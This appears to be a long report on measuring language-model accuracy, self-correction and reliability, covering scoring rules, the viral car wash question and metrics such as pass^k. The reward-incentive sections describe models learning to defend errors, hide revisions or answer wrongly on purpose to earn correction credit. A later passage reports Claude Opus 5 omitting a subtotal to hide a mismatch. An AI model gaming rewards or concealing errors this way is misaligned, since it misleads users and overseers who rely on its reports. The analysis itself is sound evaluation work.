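In one example from the grading instructions, a text about a 1962 basketball game names the wrong coach for the New York Knicks. The continuation gives the right name but adds a story about his tactics that the grader can't verify, so the grade is New Incorrect. In another example, the text praises a physicist who doesn't seem to exist. The continuation only makes his work sound less important, so the grade is Failed Fix.

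Before any training, Gemma tried to correct 48% of the false claims it was shown, defended 39% and retracted 13%. Of the attempted corrections that Gemini graded, 73% were failed fixes and 15% fixed the error. A scoring rule that gave partial credit for any response containing "actually" or "wait" would therefore mostly reward failures. Gemma did better at retracting, withdrawing the right part of the claim 69% of the time. Retracting is easier because it requires identifying only the error, not the correct answer.

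The final-answer rule would count failed fixes, retractions and defended errors all as wrong, though they affect a reader very differently. A retraction leaves the question open, while a failed fix replaces one false belief with another and makes the new one look checked.

### What the score teaches a model

Developers also use scores as rewards in training, where a model learns whatever behaviour scores highest, so the credit $w$ for a successful correction becomes an incentive.

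Suppose a model has opened with "No" on a yes-or-no question, and its further reasoning makes it likely, with probability *q*, that "No" is wrong. Switching to "Yes" earns *w* with probability *q*. Keeping "No" earns a full point with probability 1 − *q*. Switching therefore pays only if

$$q > \frac{1}{1+w}$$

| Credit for a correction | Switching pays if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|
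| 1 (final answer only) | 50% |
| 0.5 (half credit) | 67% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0 (no contradiction allowed) | Never |

Under the no-contradiction rule, a model that is 99% sure its first answer was wrong still does better by defending it, because that keeps a 1% chance of a point. The rule is fairly harmless for measuring models, but using it as a training reward teaches them to defend their mistakes. It also encourages them to move revisions into hidden reasoning. This can help the user, who then sees only the better answer, but it makes the revisions harder for anyone else to examine.

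Too much credit for a correction encourages wrong first answers. If a correction earned 1.5 points and a right first answer earned 1, a model that could answer correctly the first time would score higher by giving a wrong answer and then correcting it. A credit between 0 and 1 rewards both getting the first answer right and correcting it if it's wrong. Final-answer scoring gives a correction exactly 1 point, so the first answer doesn't affect the score.

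SCoRe, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, is the best-known attempt to train self-correction with rewards. The model answered a question, was asked to revise, and answered again. The researchers found that ordinary reinforcement learning tended to produce a model that gave its best answer first and then hardly changed it, so they trained in two stages. In the first stage, they rewarded good second answers and penalised first answers that moved away from the original model's. In the second stage, they rewarded both answers, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

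The size of such a bonus matters. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose the total reward is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Two right answers earn 2 points, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. If α is above 1, a model that could answer correctly both times would gain by getting the first answer wrong, unless something else in the training prevented it. SCoRe's first answers improved on competition mathematics, so the model evidently hadn't learned to do this.

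More recently, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma by rewarding it for good corrections and good retractions of flagged claims. Without best-of-several sampling, and with the corrections kept out of the text, training raised the share of flagged false claims that the model fixed from about 4% to 17%, and the share it properly retracted from 13% to 36%.

The reward also made the model less likely to keep true claims that the probe sometimes flagged by mistake. Before training it kept between 29% and 44% of these, depending on the run, and after training it kept almost none. One probe rewarded good corrections and another rewarded good retractions, so the model apparently earned no reward for keeping a claim. The overall effect was still positive. With corrections inserted in the text, the trained model fixed or properly retracted about three false claims per response, and changed or retracted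 about one true one. A less accurate detector could easily make the overall effect negative.

The model also learned to retract false claims, the easier behaviour, before it learned to correct them. After 60 of the 360 training steps, it properly retracted half of the flagged false claims but corrected fewer than it had before training. Prasad and colleagues had expected this, and their reward included a term that pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Without such a term, a model might learn to withdraw everything it isn't sure of.

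Finally, rewarding corrections works only as well as the grader can judge them. In an earlier version of their experiment, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma grade the corrections in words, and training on those grades made the model state more falsehoods. They attribute this to the grader's poor ability to tell good corrections from bad ones.

### Honesty needs its own score

A response's accuracy is separate from its openness about mistakes. If a response says "I said Sydney, but that was wrong. The capital is Canberra," the reader knows which statement to discard. If it opens with "Sydney" and later refers to "the capital, Canberra," it ends on the same answer, but the reader has to notice the conflict. Both responses get the same score whether the scorer grades the first answer or the final one.

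The reward used by Prasad and colleagues includes a check that comes close to measuring this openness. To pass, a correction must contain an explicit statement of what was wrong and a specific replacement. "Bear Stearns was sold to JPMorgan Chase in March 2008" fails as a correction of the claim that the bank collapsed in September 2008, because it doesn't include a statement that the earlier claim was false. The check doesn't cover whether the replacement is true, but other parts of the reward do.

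A researcher could apply the same idea to the 100 attempts. If 14 of the 20 successful corrections openly withdraw the first answer, the report can give that figure next to the scores of 65 and 80, but it shouldn't raise either score. An open retraction doesn't help a listener who has already left with the wrong answer. The five responses that go from right to wrong may also withdraw their first answers openly, and they still mislead the reader.

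Open retractions may also help in long responses. The trained model's responses contained about 9.7 false claims each when Prasad and colleagues inserted its corrections into the text and let it continue, compared with about 15.8 when they kept the corrections out. The total number of checkable claims fell only from about 63 to 59, so the drop wasn't simply due to the model making fewer claims. They suggest that the visible corrections made the model more cautious as it went on. If so, training a model to hide its corrections could make the rest of its answer worse.

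A model can revise its answer in hidden reasoning without being dishonest, just as a person can think before speaking. It is being dishonest if its visible answer misrepresents what happened. For example, Claude Opus 5 left a subtotal out of its accounting answer because showing it would have exposed a mismatch. A rule based only on the first and final answers wouldn't detect this, because the visible response never contradicts itself.

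## From one striking response to a measured success rate

In February 2026 a Mastodon user who posts as Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant all told him to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. The post spread to the forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). Four wrong answers can't show how often each assistant makes this mistake, or whether it makes similar ones elsewhere. But the question is short, has a right answer and is easy to repeat, so several people went on to measure both.

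### One run, then ten

The best-known measurement appeared within days. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway. Opper stood to gain from poor results, because the article recommends the company's tools for adding context as a remedy, but it made the data from every run available for download.

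The models got no system prompt and ran at their providers' default settings. Each had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and fill in a field with its reasoning. Wunderlich ran every model once, and later ran every model ten more times. This table sorts the models by their ten-run score:

| Right answers in ten runs | Models | Of these, right in the single run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | 3 |
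| 4 to 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 | 33 | 1 |

Overall accuracy was almost the same in the single run (11 right answers out of 53, or 20.8%) and the ten runs (106 out of 530, or 20.0%). Wunderlich wrote that the results "got worse" with ten runs, but the standard was stricter, because a model now had to be right all ten times to pass. Only five of the 11 models that had passed the single run did so.

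One run per model was therefore enough to estimate the average for the whole group and to roughly separate the more reliable models from the less reliable ones. The 11 models that passed the single run were right in 75% of their later runs, and the 42 that failed it were right in 6%. But one run was a poor basis for judging any individual model. GPT-5 passed the single run and then failed three of its ten later runs, while GLM-4.7 failed the single run and then passed six of ten.

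Perplexity's Sonar was the most extreme case. It answered correctly in the single run and then incorrectly ten times. Luck is enough to explain this, even though it looks as if something changed in between. Five of the 53 models were right exactly once in their eleven runs. If each model's one success was equally likely to fall on any of the eleven runs, there was a 38% chance that at least one of the five would succeed in the single run.

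Sonar succeeded only once, and its reasoning was strange. It argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that walking therefore pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but chose "walk". Scoring only the choice gives the first response full credit.

### Ten thousand people

Many readers objected that people would fail the question too, so Opper had the polling firm Rapidata put it to 10,000 people with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive". That beat 46 of the 53 models in Wunderlich's table, not the 48 he reported, since the five models with ten right answers and the two with eight scored higher.

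It is unclear why 28.5% of the participants chose "walk". Wunderlich described them as people with two buttons and no time to think. If careless tapping alone explained the result, 57% of the participants would have had to press a button at random, which seems like a lot. Some of those who chose "walk" presumably thought about the distance and forgot the car, an error that also appeared in the models' answers.

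He also wrote that GPT-5, at seven out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human, but the two figures measure different things. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is the share of people who answered correctly, and someone who has noticed that the car must be there would probably answer "drive" every time. GPT-5's 70% is the share of correct answers from a single model, so a user can't avoid the wrong answers by choosing a more reliable GPT-5.

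### How much ten runs can rule out

A score of seven out of ten gives only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For seven out of ten, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives about 40% to 89%, and a more cautious method gives 35% to 93%. GPT-5's true success rate on this question could therefore have been below 50% or close to 90%.

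When every run gives the same result, the limit is easy to work out. A model with true success rate $p$ gets $n$ right answers in a row with probability $p^n$. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\min} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all with the same result | If all are right, the true rate could be as low as | If all are wrong, it could be as high as |
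|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |

The last row applies to the 100 right answers out of 100 that Jo got from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short reasoning prompt.

Ten runs are too few to support several of Wunderlich's conclusions. He divided the models into those that always, sometimes or never get the question right, and wrote that for the last group the right answer "isn't accessible to them". But ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. Sonar is in this group, although it had chosen "drive" in the single run.

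The top group's scores are uncertain too, because a model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. A model whose true rate was exactly the human 71.5% would get eight or more right 42% of the time, so there's no good reason to say that the two models with eight right answers beat the average person.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent and that the success rate stays the same. They apply only to this wording in this set-up.

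### What one failure proves

A genuine screenshot of a wrong answer proves that the error is possible in that set-up, which is sometimes enough. One example refutes a company's claim that its product never makes a certain mistake, and one example is a good reason to investigate if the mistake could kill somebody.

A single response proves almost nothing about how often a model answers correctly. As the first row of the table shows, one failure fits any success rate up to 97.5%. One success is equally weak evidence. When somebody replies to a screenshot of a failure with a screenshot of the same model getting the answer right, both can come from a model that is right half the time.

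A failure doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge or can't reason in general, either. In one of Opper's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash anyway, and then chose "walk". When Jo put the question to the same model without any further instructions, it gave the wrong recommendation in all 20 trials. After each answer, he asked how the car would get washed if he walked, and the model changed 19 of the 20 answers. This shows that the model could use the fact once somebody pointed it out, but not that it could have found the problem unaided, because the follow-up question gives away most of the solution.

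### How failures reach the public

People usually learn about a model's failures from posts, which makes the failures look more common than they are. Suppose a thousand people ask a model a question that it gets wrong 1% of the time. About ten of them will see a wrong answer and one or two may post it, while nobody posts the 990 correct answers. The same post could come from a model that fails half the time, so readers can't tell from the post alone which model they are looking at.

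People also choose questions because a model got them wrong. Someone who tries 200 trick questions on a model that gets each one wrong 2% of the time will get about four wrong answers. If they publish those four as questions the model can't answer, a reader who asks the model the same questions will mostly get right answers.

The car wash question passed this test, since other people repeated it and most models kept failing. Wunderlich chose the question before making his runs and counted every result, so he didn't pick out the bad answers. But the question became famous because models fail it, so although the 20% figure fairly measures how the 53 models did on it in February 2026, it is a very poor guide to how they would do on an ordinary question.

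A viral video of a failure can leave out a lot, as one from September 2026 shows. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes the video, in which a content creator called Husk asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT answers three, spells the word out with all four e's, and repeats "three" each time Husk objects. It also identifies its model as GPT-6.

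An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can hand a question over to a stronger one, but it didn't in the video. The clip can't support Landymore's view of it as a reminder that chatbots remain "as prone as ever" to such mistakes, because it shows only one conversation with an older model. The repeated answers of "three" count as one attempt, because each new reply had the earlier ones in its input.

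The clip is much better evidence about ChatGPT as a product than about GPT-6. The voice mode gave the wrong name for its own model and didn't consult the stronger model even when the user kept objecting. Husk asked why not, and the employee called it a good point. A user would be right to count these failures against ChatGPT, whichever model was running.

Publicity also makes a question less reliable for later tests, because articles about it end up in training data and search results. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company researcher Marina Danilevsky says the example will no longer work because "It's been learned." In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, all six models chose to take the car, but at least one of them could look up the solution. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which had been right in four of its ten runs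 in February, cited web pages about the car wash test and named two models that pass it.

In another poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.2 recommended driving, although it had failed all ten runs in February. It may have learned the question, OpenAI may have updated the model, or the model may have been able to succeed occasionally all along, which ten failures can't rule out. In a third poll, Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, the models disagreed, with Grok, Claude Sonnet and Kimi recommending walking. Danilevsky's statement was evidently too broad, but a right answer to a famous question is weaker evidence of reliability than a right answer to a new one.

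### The same model at 0% and at 100%

A success rate depends on the test set-up, and Jo showed how much it can vary for the same model. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, using six versions of the prompt and running each 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. STAR stands for situation, task, action and result.

| What the model received besides the question | Right out of 20 | 95% interval |
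|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0–17% |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 | 0–17% |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 | 12–54% |
| Role and STAR | 17 | 62–97% |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 | 75–100% |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 20 | 83–100% |

The facts in the third row included that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, but the model still told the user to walk in 14 of 20 trials. STAR did far better without adding any facts, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Jo attributes the improvement to STAR making the model write down the goal before it recommends anything. The transcripts fit this explanation, since the stated task was about getting the car there in all 17 successes with role and STAR, and about the person in the three failures.

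Jo also attributed ten more percentage points to the facts and five to the background, but the samples are too small to support this. If the last version were no better than role and STAR alone, a gap as wide as 17 versus 20 would still appear in about 23% of experiments.

His first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every response that mentioned both as ambiguous. Under this method, every set-up scored 0%. If he had stopped there, he would have mistakenly reported that no prompt helps.

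People who test chat products one response at a time have the same problem but can't see it. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) collected 89 such responses between March and May 2026, using prompts about a dirty car 100 feet from the car wash. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 failed in ChatGPT and passed in Microsoft Copilot. The product may have made the difference, but Copilot also got a longer prompt that told it not to search the web or the user's files, and the comparison used only one response from each product.

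Horrocks also found that DeepSeek R1, with reasoning on, failed in April and passed in May. He attributes the change to an update. He may be right, but even without an update, a model that is right half the time would fail and then pass in one out of four pairs of runs. Chance could also explain the results for Mistral's assistant, which he thinks got worse after a new model replaced the old one.

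His methodology page, *The Carwash Test*, defends using a single response by saying that most deployed systems, such as voice interfaces and automated pipelines, don't get a second turn. This is a good reason to score the first answer rather than the one given after "are you sure?", but a tester could still open ten fresh conversations and score the first answer in each. The page also lists variation within a system among the things the method reveals, but one response per set-up can't show that variation.

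Horrocks found that GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, with reasoning off, all gave the same wrong answer word for word, which is hard to explain by chance. He concludes that they share a response path. Whatever the cause, those four failures should count as closer to one observation than to four.

### From one question to a class of questions

Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten of Opper's runs of the car wash question. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested it on 100 brainteasers of 20 types, ten times each, and it was right 80.3% of the time. That was the best score of the eight models tested, and GPT-4o had the lowest, at 39.7%. Repeating the car wash question more times could not have predicted the 80.3% score. To learn whether a model tends to overlook unstated requirements, a researcher needs many questions that contain them.

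In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap, a collection of 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include numbers that make a calculation seem relevant. For example, a user might ask for help planning how to carry water in a slotted spoon or fill up an electric car at a petrol station. The researchers call the underlying fault salience bias, in which a conspicuous detail, such as a short distance, distracts the model from an unstated condition. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models stayed below 30%.

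These percentages are not everyday failure rates, and Wu, Xue and colleagues don't present them as such. They had strong models attempt each draft, kept the drafts that produced failures and rewrote those in which a model identified the problem too easily. Like viral screenshots, the collection therefore overrepresents failures, in this case by design. The scoring is also strict. In 13.5% of its responses, Opus 4.7 identified the problem early but still went along with the request, and these count as failures. Opus 4.7 also served as a judge and rewrote drafts while the researchers built the collection, which may have affected its score in either direction.

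In the collection, models did worse as the number of distracting figures rose. Wu, Xue and colleagues also revisited cases where a model's response mentioned the trap but complied anyway. When they asked four models about the fact alone, more than 90% of the answers were right. They infer that salience bias suppresses knowledge the models have. For these cases the inference is sound but unsurprising, because the responses had already identified the problem. The experiment doesn't cover responses that never mentioned it, where missing knowledge is a more serious possibility.

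All of these tests have a weakness that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, identified. "Drive" is the right answer for a model that has thought about the car. It is also what a model answers if it simply leans towards driving. To separate the two, they pair each question with one in which the hidden requirement is gone. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. If $p_A$ is the probability of "drive" when the requirement applies and $p_R$ the probability when it doesn't, the model's selectivity is

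$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always recommends driving scores 100% on the original question and has a selectivity of zero.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs, covering many everyday situations, and had people check that a small edit really reversed the best answer. They then drew seven answers to each question from ten models as they stood in July 2026:

| | Follows the requirement when it applies | Follows it when it doesn't | Selectivity |
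|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Opus 4.6 came first on the ordinary measure and fourth on the paired one. The human scores are inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which the raters agreed.

The same fault appears in riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Opus 4.6 solved 98.8% of the riddles but correctly answered only 30.1% of the versions without the trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91.1% of those versions correctly, so the fault isn't inherent to the technology. But Opus's result suggests that a model could learn to pass the car wash test by treating every short question about a nearby place as a trick, without getting better at such problems.

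Li and colleagues also tested how the choice depends on distance by computing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" in seven open models, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a car wash and once for a coffee shop. A model that applied the rule that a car wash requires the car would prefer driving there at every distance. None of the seven showed that pattern. The preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the car wash only shifted it towards driving. Six of the models switched to "drive" between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

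The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings of the car wash question. It did so because it had little preference for walking to begin with, even for a coffee 10 metres away. In Opper's test, the same model was right once in ten runs. The two tests differed in several ways. For example, Li and colleagues read the probabilities directly and didn't let the model write anything first. Neither figure is therefore the model's real success rate.

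STAR scored 20 out of 20 in Jo's test, but a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have done the same. The task statements in his transcripts suggest that STAR did more than that, but he had no paired gift-card version to test it. Li and colleagues tried three prompts, including one that has the model break its goal down into steps, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04.

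Models also make the car wash mistake on other questions. The ten models Li and colleagues tested did worst on questions in which some object has to be at the destination. They followed that requirement in 73% of answers, compared with at least 92% for every other type of requirement. GPT-5.4 followed it in 47%. When the errand was to have new tires fitted across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

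### Repeated tests on newer models

Most of these results are for models that newer ones had replaced by late 2026, and none of these studies ran the car wash question repeatedly on the strongest models of December. The closest repeated test uses a related task. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes 30 engineering problems that contradict themselves and should be rejected. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of them in one run, 26 in another and 29 in a third, so a single run could have given a rate of 77% or 97%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, rejecting 28, 29 and 28, and could look better or worse than Opus 5 depending on which runs were compared.

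The researchers then repeated the test. Opus 5's score fell by more than the spread of its three earlier runs, while Sonnet 5.5's fell only from 28 to 27. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the Opus 5 name or whether three runs had been too few to show how much its results vary. They had also found two gaps between newer and older versions of a model, each based on one run of the older version. Only one gap remained when they collected the answers again.

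## Measuring consistency across runs, tasks and models

Claude Opus 5's three totals on the impossible engineering problems didn't show whether it kept missing the same problems or missed different ones each time. A tester who keeps the result of every run on every problem can find out. Different ways of summarising those results can favour different models.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

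The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. Pass@k is useful in programming when someone can test each attempt and keep one that works. Pass^k is a better guide in customer service, where nobody checks the answers before customers see them. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) credits τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, with introducing pass^k. OpenAI's "4/4 reliability" is pass^k with *k* set to 4.

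If a model succeeded in *c* of *n* runs on a question, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the estimate of pass^k is the share of those choices that contain only successes. For eight successes in ten runs:

| *k* | pass@k | pass^k | 0.8 to the power *k* |
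|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 62.2% | 64% |
| 4 | 100% | 33.3% | 41% |
| 8 | 100% | 2.2% | 16.8% |

There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one of them excludes both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8%, more than seven times as much.

The gap arises because the observed 80% is only an estimate, and after it is raised to the eighth power, an overestimate adds more than an equal underestimate takes away. Suppose many testers each run a model ten times, and its true success rate is exactly 80%, so the correct pass^8 is 16.8%. If each tester raised their observed rate to the eighth power, their results would average 28.7%. With the counting formula, their results would average 16.8%, but most testers would get a number far from that, because the formula gives 100%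 after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after fewer.

Ten runs are therefore too few to estimate pass^8 precisely for a single question. If a model succeeds in eight of ten runs, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 49% to 94%, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 63% for pass^8. The counting formula becomes useful when a test has hundreds of questions, because the estimation errors on individual questions then largely cancel out. Raising the test's average accuracy to the power *k* can't replace the formula, because two models with the same average can differ widely in pass^k, as the 4/4 example showed.

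Even a good estimate of pass^k reflects only the conditions that varied between attempts. Agarwal and colleagues had simulated users with different personalities bring tasks to a customer-support agent, and pass rates on the same task were 50% or 100% depending on the personality. The test had only 19 conversations, so the gap could easily be chance, but repeating one scripted conversation could not have revealed such a difference.

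For tasks with graded scores instead of a right or wrong result, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the score of the worst run and the average of the worst fifth of runs. Worst-run comparisons should use the same number of runs for every model, because a model's lowest score can only fall or stay the same as runs are added.

### Outcome consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that treats dependable failure the same as dependable success. They call it outcome consistency. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, it is

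$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

With five runs, a task adds 1 to the sum if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A model that always fails therefore scores 1. The 33 models that failed the car wash question in all ten of Wunderlich's runs would score 1 on it, while GPT-5, which answered correctly in seven of its ten runs, would score 0.16. This is acceptable in a measure of consistency, but the score is misleading unless the accuracy is reported with it.

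With few runs the measure also comes out too high. A model that succeeds half the time is as unpredictable as possible and should score 0. In five runs, though, it has a 2/32 chance of five identical results, a 10/32 chance of a four-to-one split and a 20/32 chance of a three-to-two split. Its expected score is therefore (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04)/32 = 0.2. In general, for *K* runs and a true success rate *p*,

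$$E[(2\hat p-1)^2] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

A tester can remove this bias by reporting (*KC* − 1)/(*K* − 1) instead of *C*. For five runs and *C* = 0.2, the result is 0.

Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. Its minimum at an average accuracy *a* is (2*a* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is 0.36 at 20% accuracy, 0 at 50% and 0.81 at 95%. A weak model can become less consistent as it improves if it learns to solve some tasks only part of the time.

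### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and file handling. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks and excluded the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them.

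Every model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data, and after each task they asked the model how confident it was. They computed twelve metrics from the results:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
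| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without rule violations, severity of the violations |

The Brier score here is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

Outcome consistency was low in all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Models tended to choose the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Consistent failure could also contribute, since a model that fails a task every time counts as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues use this to explain why some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

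Predictability improved unevenly. Calibration was clearly better in recent models, especially Claude models. AUROC rose on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and even fell in some of the newest models. Those models' confidence scores matched their overall success rate more closely but were no better at separating failed tasks from successful ones, which makes the scores a poor basis for deciding which answers to check.

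The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability lags behind accuracy.

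There are good reasons to doubt that comparison. Resistance to tool failures and to changed formats makes up two-ninths of the overall score, and most models were already close to the maximum on both, leaving little room to improve. Outcome consistency makes up only one-ninth, and measuring it with five runs shrinks any real gain by a fifth. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults. If more of the newer models are reasoning models, the extra randomness could have hidden some of their progress.

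The weights are also a matter of judgement. The order of actions, for example, matters to an auditor but hardly at all to someone who wants a fact. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and sensibly suggest that users choose weights to suit their purpose, but a different choice could produce a different trend. The Brier score, which alone represents predictability, isn't independent of accuracy. A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%.

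These objections cast more doubt on the overall trend than on the individual findings. Outcome consistency was low even though measuring it over five runs inflates it, and the weighting doesn't explain why AUROC failed to rise on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger on easier tests. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the reliability metrics to five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on a test of reproducing published research. The most accurate model was also the most consistent. The average pass rate was 93%, and at that level outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.74. But high accuracy had not made the models predictable,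 because their own estimates of their chance of success averaged only 32%.

Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't estimate this probability, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an agent or which mix of tasks it will face. For a defined set of questions, pass^k is closer to the engineering definition than Rabanser and colleagues' overall score is.

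### Failures that recur and failures that come and go

In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models from late 2026 the same 97 simulated industrial quality projects, three times each. In each project, the model has to check whether the data can support the next analysis, then continue, take another route or stop. An attempt succeeds only if every such decision is right. Across the models, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37%, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

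Those rates also reveal how many tasks each model failed every time. Tasks that count towards pass@3 but not pass^3 had mixed results, and tasks that don't count towards pass@3 failed in all three attempts:

| Model | Failed all three | Mixed | Passed all three | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65 | 4 | 28 | 33% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 5 | 23 | 29% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 8 | 20 | 29% | 21% |
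| GLM-5.3-Flash | 61 | 17 | 19 | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 75 | 12 | 10 | 23% | 10% |
| All 13 models | 869 | 145 | 247 | 31% | 20% |

GLM-5.3-Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on pass@3 but clearly loses to it on pass^3. A user who can recognise a good result might prefer GLM, but one who has to accept whatever comes back would be better off with Astra.

Of the 1,014 model-task combinations with at least one failure, 86% failed all three attempts. More attempts, or a vote among them, would help little in most of these cases. Some would eventually succeed, though, because a model with a 30% chance of success on a task still fails three times in a row 34% of the time. Three attempts are enough to show that most failures here recur, but too few to show that a model can never complete a particular task.

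All 13 models failed one task in the same way. In the task, inspectors on an electronics line disagree about which boards to reject, so the factory rewrites its criteria and tests the inspectors again. In this version, they fail the second test too, so the project should stop. Every model calculated the inspectors' agreement correctly but then analysed the production records anyway. GPT-6 Astra did so even though it wrote that the rewrite had not established a reliable measurement system.

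A model that repeatedly fails at a task may still be able to do it. Peng and colleagues added to the instructions that stopping for a good reason counts as finishing. GPT-6 Astra then chose correctly in 79% of the decisions where it should stop or change route, up from 23%. It also became too cautious, and its accuracy where it should continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on the decisions where they should stop or change route.

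The scoring rule also makes some failures look worse than they are, because running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the report warns against using the result. Experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the models estimated that, in cases where the model should have stopped or changed route, 47% of reports relied on invalid evidence. The automatic scorer found the wrong route in about 80% of such decisions.

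### More questions or more runs

Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between asking more questions and repeating the ones they have. If there are *N* questions with *R* runs each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(B + \frac{W}{R}\right)$$

*B* is the variance of the true success rates between questions, and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance between runs of the same question. More runs per question reduce only the *W* part, while more questions reduce both parts.

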